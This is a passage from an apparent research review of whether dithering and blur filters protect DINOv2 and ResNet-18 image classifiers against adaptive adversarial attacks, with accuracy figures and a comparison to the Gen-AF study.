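The study also tests an attacker who knows about the dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, so this attacker rounds the image while computing the attack but calculates gradients as if the rounding had changed nothing. Against dithering and blur on DINOv2, the best version of this attack lowered classification accuracy only from 79.6% to 77.3%. Against dithering alone, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 69.3%.

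This is some evidence that the filter resists an informed attacker, but the attack may be weak. When the attacker rounded the image at every step, even the undefended model was 91.6% accurate, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA, so the gradients must have been poor. The attack as described also imitates only the rounding, although an attacker could include the blurring exactly because it is easy to differentiate.

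The small perturbation budget matters too. In the Gen-AF study, Zhou and colleagues applied 19 kinds of image processing to traffic signs under attacks of 10 brightness steps. Even at the harshest settings, AdvEncoder changed more than 40% of predictions, and PAP changed more than 55% unless the filter was Gaussian blur. Those tests used universal patterns on small ResNet-18 networks, so they don't contradict the DINOv2 results. But they suggest operators should test a filter at the largest perturbation an attacker might plausibly use, since a filter strong enough to remove it may also remove detail the model needs.
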